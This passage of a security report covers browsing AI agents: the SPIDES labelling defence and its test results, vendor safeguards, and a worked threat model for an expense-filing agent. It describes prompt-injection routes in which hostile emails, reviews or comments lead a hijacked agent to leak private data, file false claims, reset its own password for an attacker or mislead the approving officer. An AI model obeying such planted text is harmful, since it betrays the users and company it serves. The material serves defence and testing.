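Suppose the agent needs to check which card the shop has saved. When it inspects the variable that holds this information, the harness restricts who can read the context to the user and the shop. The context remains Trusted, so the purchase can go ahead without approval.

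If the agent inspects the review, the context becomes Untrusted. The model may now try to do whatever the reviewer wants, but it can't send an email from the user's account without approval, because clicks on a trusted email site have to pass the trusted-action test. It can't type the card details into the reviewer's website either, because that site isn't an authorised reader. The legitimate purchase now needs approval as well. The agent could have avoided this by having the quarantined model summarise the review, then passing the summary to the user without reading it.

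Under the either-test rule, the agent may type private data into any website while the context is Trusted, because no attacker has influenced the decision. SPIDES therefore doesn't stop an agent from leaking data by mistake, as BrowserOS did in SOPBench when it summarised a page containing a private frame.

### The test on 28 websites

To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed network of 28 websites with 470 pages. It has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are designed to cause an unauthorised action and half to leak private data. The hostile content comes from users' posts in 29 attacks, from embedded frames in 16 and from the attacker's own website in 11.

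The team ran the whole test five times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They generally assumed that hostile text would take over any model that read it. The table shows the range across the models. The figures for the undefended agent, and the task completion rates for SOPGuard and UCM, combine separate results from the paper's appendix.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
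|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

SOPGuard is meant to stop data leaking to another origin, which only 17 of the 56 attacks tried to do. Its high attack success rate is mainly due to harmful actions outside that scope. UCM blocked all 50 attacks that used planted instructions, but the other six, which used false data, succeeded in 43.3% to 63.3% of runs.

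The team also built UCM+, an extended version of UCM whose quarantined model can return free text that stays hidden from the agent. UCM+ and SPIDES both stopped every attack, but the agent completes more tasks with SPIDES.

The agent completed fewer tasks with SPIDES than without it on three of the models, and more on the two Claude Opus models. With Opus 5.5, part of the gain came from hiding passwords that would otherwise have triggered the provider's own safety filter. Depending on the model, a run cost an estimated $0.17 to $0.66 without SPIDES and $0.37 to $1.42 with it.

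SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The study's ideal user never approves an unsafe request, but a real user who sees nearly two requests per task may start approving them without reading, and the result of zero successful attacks would then no longer hold. Agents inspected hidden values between 1.1 and 2.7 times per task on average, so these requests are part of normal use.

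### Who will supply the labels?

MicroNet's labels were correct because the researchers wrote them. On the real web, SPIDES depends on site operators to label their pages accurately and keep the labels up to date. If a user trusts a dishonest site, its operator can mark an attacker's text as Trusted.

Missing labels are probably the bigger problem. SPIDES treats an unlabelled element on a trusted site as Trusted and Public. If the firm's owner added an unlabelled bank site to the trusted list, SPIDES would let the agent send the account balance anywhere. If the owner added an unlabelled billing site, the agent would read a hostile comment there as trusted text. Leaving the bank off the list doesn't help, because SPIDES would then apply its looser rules to payments. A site's operator has to label its elements before SPIDES can protect the site's users.

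Writing the labelling rules may be manageable. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules per site to cover GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules from page code with all the text removed, so that hostile text couldn't mislead it. It missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, 5.8% of them on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. These misses matter because one wrong label was enough to let some attacks through UCM.

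Iqbal argues that operators can't label everything, because other companies' scripts add content while the page is loading. INTACT, Iqbal's alternative, records which script created or changed each element. It then shows the model one element at a time, so a sentence in an advertisement can't influence what the agent does with the payment button. The user has to approve any action on a third party's element.

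On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for approval. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks. It trusts whatever the site itself delivers, which can include users' comments. Site operators are well placed to label comments but not other companies' scripts, so INTACT and operators' labels could complement each other.

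SPIDES also works only with accessibility snapshots, which are text outlines of a page. An agent that uses screenshots would need another way to label what it sees. Even with text, the snapshot tool sometimes merges a review with the trusted text around it, so the team had to modify the tool to keep the two labels separate. UCM works with screenshots because it hides content in the page before the agent sees the page.

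SPIDES has two further gaps within a single site. A reader label can name an email service but not one person who uses it, so SPIDES can miss a message sent to the wrong recipient. SPIDES also assumes that a site does nothing important until the agent submits a form, which is untrue of a site that publishes or saves text as the agent types.

### Should browsers restore the same-origin policy?

Wang and colleagues think the same-origin policy is still the right rule and that browsers should apply it to agents. SOPGuard prompts the user for approval, which turns an automatic transfer into one the user has chosen, and the policy has always allowed transfers that users choose. Trail of Bits also wants to extend the policy, because developers already understand it and it has worked for decades.

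Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the policy is neither sufficient nor necessary. To show that it isn't sufficient, they placed a hostile message on a social network, telling the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard didn't block the copying, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address but required approval to save the profile, and the simulated user refused each time.

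The other example is a harmless task in which the agent compares a speaker's price on two shopping sites, so it has to carry the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, making 33 requests in total, while SPIDES asked in only four runs, making nine.

These examples are good evidence that origins are too coarse. A site can hold both private messages and public posts, and much useful work involves several sites. But a browser already has every page's origin, while almost no site has the labels that SPIDES requires. For now, an origin check seems worth having for sites without labels, though it won't stop attacks within one site or harmful actions that transfer no data.

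### What the vendors have deployed

Of the four main vendors, Google has described the design closest to this research. Google says Chrome combines fixed rules with defences that only reduce the chance of an attack. Its User Alignment Critic, the reviewing model that reads only metadata, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. According to 9to5Google, if the critic vetoes an action, the planning model must try again, and control returns to the user after repeated failures.

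Chrome reverses the dual-LLM pattern by protecting the model that checks the plan, the critic, rather than the model that makes it. The critic should catch an agent that tries to open the password vault while paying an invoice. It might miss a payment of the right amount to the wrong account, because it can't read the invoice.

Chrome also limits which sites an agent can use for each task. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* explains that the agent can read and act on some sites but can only read others. If the billing page were read-only, a comment there couldn't make the agent post the owner's bank balance in a reply.

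The other vendors rely more on blocked sites, separate sessions and approval requests:

| Vendor | Limits on what the agent can reach | Checks before or during actions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A set of permitted sites for each task; frames from unrelated sites hidden | A critic model; confirmation before some payments, messages and forms |
| OpenAI | A cloud browser with its own cookies; a sign-in form hidden from the model | Confirmation before payments, bookings and, by default, new websites |
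| Anthropic | Some sensitive categories blocked, such as banking | Permission prompts, or Claude's own review in the more permissive mode |
| Perplexity | Local files blocked for everyone; other sites blocked only if the user adds them | Injection detection; confirmation before sensitive actions |

These controls restrict which sites the agent can reach or require the user's approval at certain steps. None of them tracks data from the page where the agent reads it to where the agent sends it. Some have already failed, including Anthropic's permission prompts and Perplexity's first block on local files.

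## How is a threat model written for one deployment?

A general list of threats has to cover every kind of agent, so a company still needs to work out which attacks matter for its own agent. *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (Onofri, 2025), a talk for the web standards body W3C, organises this work around four questions from a 2014 book by Shostack: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did the job well.

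In this invented example, employees of a 200-person company email receipts to a shared inbox. An agent in a hosted browser opens each new email, reads the receipt and files a claim in a web application for expenses. A finance officer approves the claims, and the company pays them along with salaries.

### List the assets and permitted actions

The assets are the money the company pays out in claims, the mail in the inbox, employees' bank details, and the agent's logins to both sites. Hotel bills can reveal home addresses and travel plans, so even an attacker who doesn't want the money may want to steal the mail.

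The team then compares what the agent's accounts can do with what the job requires. Suppose the company gave the agent the same access as a human clerk.

| Action | Allowed at first | Needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail and attachments | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Send or forward mail | Yes | No, the application notifies employees itself | Remove |
| Create and submit claims | Yes | Yes | Keep, up to £300 a claim |
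| Change employees' bank details | Yes | No | Remove |
| Approve claims | No | No | Leave blocked |
| Open other websites | Yes | No | Block at the network proxy |

Removing the unneeded permissions takes little effort, and the limits hold however persuasive the attacker's text is. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency, roughly an AI system's ability to do more than it should, is third on OWASP's 2026 list. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which backs the project, advises companies in an OWASP release (2026) to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". Zenity has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice fits the attacks described earlier.

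### Draw the data flows and assign the layers

The diagram for this deployment has seven flows, with MAESTRO's layers in brackets:

1. An email and its attachments arrive in the inbox (2).
2. The harness opens the email and passes its text and images to the model (1, 2, 3).
3. The model chooses an action, and the harness performs it in the hosted browser (1, 3, 4).
4. The browser sends the claim to the expenses application under the agent's login (4, 6).
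5. The harness saves screenshots and a record of each action (5).
6. The agent writes notes, such as how to categorise taxi receipts, and loads them again for later emails (2).
7. The finance officer approves the claim, and payroll pays it.

The last flow is outside the agent, but it belongs in the diagram because it is where money leaves the company. Layer 7 is empty unless the expenses application has an AI assistant that the agent could ask for help.

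Onofri recommends paying particular attention to the points where outside input enters. Onofri's diagram shows user input and web content as separate inputs. In this deployment, both arrive through the inbox, so an employee's request to charge a hotel to a certain project comes in the same way as a stranger's email. The harness can't use the channel to determine which text carries authorized instructions.

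### State who is trusted

The company decides to trust the harness, the browser vendor and the servers of the two web applications. It assumes that the finance officer is honest, but not that the officer reads every claim carefully.

Sorting emails by sender isn't enough, because an employee may in good faith forward a hotel bill containing text that someone else wrote. Verifying the sender helps against a stranger who impersonates an employee, but not against hostile text in a real employee's attachment.

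The model is also untrusted, because it has always read an email by the time it fills in a claim. A system like SPIDES, which restricts the agent once its context contains untrusted text, would therefore ask for approval of every claim.

The document should also state two further assumptions, because they could turn out to be false. One is that the vendor's browser is sound. Mudryi and colleagues give the example of a tampered container image whose browser driver sends out all session cookies from every new worker. The other is that the model has no aims of its own. The company can leave a model with its own aims out of the analysis, but the permission limits would restrict that model too.

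### List the entry routes

An attacker's text could reach the model through:

- the body of an email, in visible or hidden text
- an attached PDF or a photograph of a receipt
- a web page that the agent opens from a link
- a comment or other field in the expenses application
- a note that the agent saved while reading an earlier email

An attacker could also bypass the model by compromising the browser vendor or stealing a session cookie.

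MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers the first two routes in a single technique, which explicitly includes instructions inside images and invoices. Another ATLAS technique is finding out what triggers an agent. That takes little effort here, since any email starts the agent without any action by an employee.

Blocking other websites closes the third route. The team can't close the first two without ending the service, so it has to assume that hostile text will sometimes reach the model.

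### Follow each route to its consequences

To find the consequences, the team can assume that the attacker fully controls the model and list what the attacker could do with the agent's accounts. With the original permissions, the worst case was probably that the attacker would change employees' bank details just before payday. With the reduced permissions, the attacker could still submit false claims or copy private mail into a claim's comment field, where other employees might read it.

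Password resets are easier to overlook. Suppose the expenses application sends reset links for the agent's account to the shared inbox. A hijacked agent could request a reset, open the link and set a password the attacker chose in advance. The attacker could then log in without the agent. Blocking other websites wouldn't prevent this, because no data has to leave the two permitted sites.

Some harm can occur without anyone hijacking the agent. For example, a forged receipt for £280 may lead to a false claim even if the agent does exactly what it should. This is ordinary expenses fraud, but the agent may make it easier if a human clerk would have noticed the forgery.

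### Choose the controls

The strongest control would be planner-executor separation with a fixed plan, which suits this task because filing expenses is much the same each time. Hostile text could then falsify only the amount, date, seller and category on a claim. The invented company uses a commercial agent that chooses its own clicks, so it can't use this control and has to rely on limits around the agent.

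| Attack path | Phase | Layers | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in an email or receipt steers the model | Initial access | 1, 2, 3 | The vendor's detector and model training | New wording gets through |
| An attacker steals cookies through the vendor's browser | Initial access | 4, 6 | Short sessions, security terms in the contract | The company can't inspect the vendor's systems |
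| The agent redirects an employee's payments | Post-exploitation | 3, 6 | No permission to change bank details | A flaw in the application's permission check |
| The agent submits a false claim | Post-exploitation | 3, 6 | £300 limit, approval by the finance officer | Several small claims, or a careless approval |
| The agent sends private mail outside | Post-exploitation | 3, 4, 6 | No outgoing mail, no other websites | Private text in a claim's comment field |
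| The agent resets its own password for the attacker | Post-exploitation | 2, 3, 6 | Reset links go to an administrator | Other services that still use the shared inbox for resets |
| The agent saves a hostile instruction in its notes | Post-exploitation | 1, 2 | Only finance staff may write notes | The original email stays in the inbox |
| A flood of emails stops genuine claims | Neither phase | 2, 3, 5 | A cap on total volume, with a queue for known employees | Delays for everyone else |
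| Staff see private receipts in saved screenshots | No attacker needed | 5 | Restricted access, deletion after 30 days | Misuse by people with access |

The cap on emails has to cover the total from all senders because a limit per sender is easy to avoid. Mudryi and colleagues describe a botnet that overwhelms the agent by rotating through 1,000 network addresses, each of which stays below the limit.

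Some rows don't fit into initial access or post-exploitation. The flood needs no foothold in the agent, and the screenshots can expose data without an attack. Both still belong in the table because leaving them out would hide real problems.

### Score the risks

Many teams rate each path as low, medium or high. Rough numbers for likelihood and loss are more useful if the team keeps the two separate. For example, a £300 false claim once a year and a £30,000 leak with a 1% chance each year both cost £300 a year on average, but the company might struggle to recover from the leak and would hardly notice the claim.

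Likelihood is hard to estimate from past incidents. Practitioners again put prompt injection first on OWASP's 2026 list, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. The count could be low because attacks are rare or because victims don't recognise them, so it is a poor basis for a low likelihood score.

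The company can make its own estimate instead. **The figures below are invented to show the method:**

- The inbox receives 50 hostile emails a year.
- Each has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent.
- Containment, meaning the limits on permissions and the finance officer's approval, stops 95% of hijacks from causing harm.

The yearly chance of at least one hijack is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Each email has a 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 chance of causing harm, so the yearly chance of harm is 1 − 0.9995^50, or about 2.5%.

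The attacker chooses how many emails to send. With 500 instead of 50, a hijack becomes almost certain and the chance of harm rises to about 22%. The formula assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to 50 copies of the same message.

### Check whether one weakness defeats both defences

The 2.5% also depends on containment working equally well against every hijack. Suppose the finance officer sees only a short summary of each claim, written by the agent. To measure containment, the company gave the officer false claims with honest summaries, and the officer caught nearly all of them. But an attacker who controls the agent also controls the summary, so the same text that hijacks the agent may also lead the officer to approve a claim that the original receipt would have exposed.

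The next table, also with invented figures, shows the effect. The attacker's text defeats containment completely in some share of hijacks, and containment still stops 95% of the rest.

| Hijacks that also defeat containment | Share of all hijacks stopped | Yearly chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 7% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 23% |
| All | 0% | 40% |

Even a 10% overlap nearly triples the chance of harm. The same problem could arise if the company had a second model review each claim and let it read the same email, particularly if the two models were closely related.

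The remedy is to base containment on things the attacker's text can't change. The approval screen could show the original receipt next to the amount, and take the employee's name and bank account from payroll records. The permission limits already do this, since the expenses application refuses to change bank details whatever the agent writes. If the company can afford only one improvement, changing the approval screen seems better than adding another filter on incoming mail.

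### Decide what to test

The company needs three kinds of test, all on copies of the inbox and the expenses application.

**Can hostile emails hijack the agent?** Testers send emails with harmless instructions and record whether the agent follows them. The company would need about 300 varied emails without a hijack to be fairly confident that the true hijack rate is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no hijacks in 300 independent attempts only about 5% of the time. Testing the same email 300 times would show much less. The result applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

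To check whether containment holds, testers replace the model's choices with harmful actions, such as opening the bank details page, so they don't have to wait for a successful injection. About 60 varied attempts without a failure would support a containment rate of 95%.

**Do the two defences fail together?** Testers run the emails that hijacked the agent through the complete process, including the finance officer's approval. The officer shouldn't know which claims are tests. This test is the most likely to reveal the problem with the summaries, which a company would miss if it tested its defences separately.

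Mudryi and colleagues recommend adding every successful exploit to a set of tests that developers repeat after each change. MITRE is also preparing playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. The expenses team would have to adapt these playbooks to a browser.

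### Decide when to revise

A change to the model, the harness, the agent's permissions, the permitted websites or the approval screen should trigger a review. Many of these changes look minor. For example, a manager might let the agent reply to employees whose receipts are unreadable. That would restore its ability to send mail, so the estimate of 95% containment would no longer be valid.

The vendor of a hosted agent may also replace the model without any decision by the company. The contract should require notice of such changes, and the company could repeat a small set of tests every month in case the vendor doesn't give notice. An incident or a published attack on the same product should also prompt a review.

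### What STRIDE, OWASP, ATLAS and W3C each add

**STRIDE** stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team can check each flow in the diagram for these six threats. The table of attack paths misses repudiation, which means denying an action. If an employee denies making a claim, the company may not be able to tell whether the employee requested it, the agent made a mistake or a stranger's text caused it. Storing the original email with each claim would help.

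Prompt injection also fits STRIDE's "elevation of privilege" category, since an attacker who steers the agent gains its authority. But an analyst who doesn't already know that text on a page can steer the agent wouldn't learn it from STRIDE's six categories.

**OWASP** has two relevant lists. The one for agents, which OWASP (2025) published on December 9, 2025, is the closer match. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, memory poisoning, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. The last category covers polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions, so it applies to the problem with the summaries. The categories for communication between agents and unexpected code execution matter less here because the company runs one agent that can't execute code.

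Sotiropoulos and colleagues give a specific case for six of the ten categories. The exploitation of trust isn't one of the six, so their work gives the company little help in estimating how often approvals fail. The 2026 list for applications built on language models is broader. It includes misinformation and runaway resource use, which the team might otherwise overlook, but it is less relevant to what an agent does in its accounts.

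**MITRE ATLAS** is more detailed. Its July 2026 release groups techniques under 16 goals and labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, in rising order of real-world evidence. Planting prompts through email and poisoning an agent's memory are "demonstrated", while sending data out through an agent's tools is "realized". The labels help separate attacks that criminals already use from those that researchers have only shown to work. They don't give probabilities, and they cover agents of all kinds, so a realized technique may never have affected a browsing agent.

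Cunningham and Dotter say that ATLAS now has monthly releases, so the threat model should record which release the team used. The team would also need ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, for ordinary attacks on the company's network and accounts. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes ATT&CK version 20, released in October, which adds techniques that involve AI.

**W3C's work** is most useful for running the exercise. Onofri suggests the card game Elevation of ML, in which players draw a threat, decide whether it applies to the diagram and score a point if it does. The game should make it easier to include the finance officer, who knows what the approval screen shows. However, much of Onofri's diagram covers how developers train and store a model, which the company leaves to its vendor, and it doesn't show the company's approval process or payments. W3C's Threat Modeling Community Group also has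 a shared threat model for agentic browsers, and Onofri invites contributions to it.

| Aid | Version | Best use in this example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six fixed categories | Checking each data flow | No explanation of how text can steer an agent |
| OWASP list for agents | December 2025 | Quick check for missing kinds of risk | No data flows or likelihoods |
| OWASP list for language model applications | August 2026 | Wider check of the application | Less detail on an agent's actions |
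| MITRE ATLAS | July 2026 release | Naming attack steps and judging the evidence for them | No estimate for a particular deployment |
| W3C talk | September 2025 | Organising the work and involving non-specialists | No approvals or payments in the diagram |

A small company could start with the four questions and STRIDE, check for omissions against OWASP's list for agents, and consult ATLAS only for the attack paths it considers serious. Onofri warns against importing a ready-made threat model without checking the results. In this example, the most dangerous mistake was giving the agent a clerk's permission to change bank details, and the team could have found it only by checking the settings of its own expenses application.
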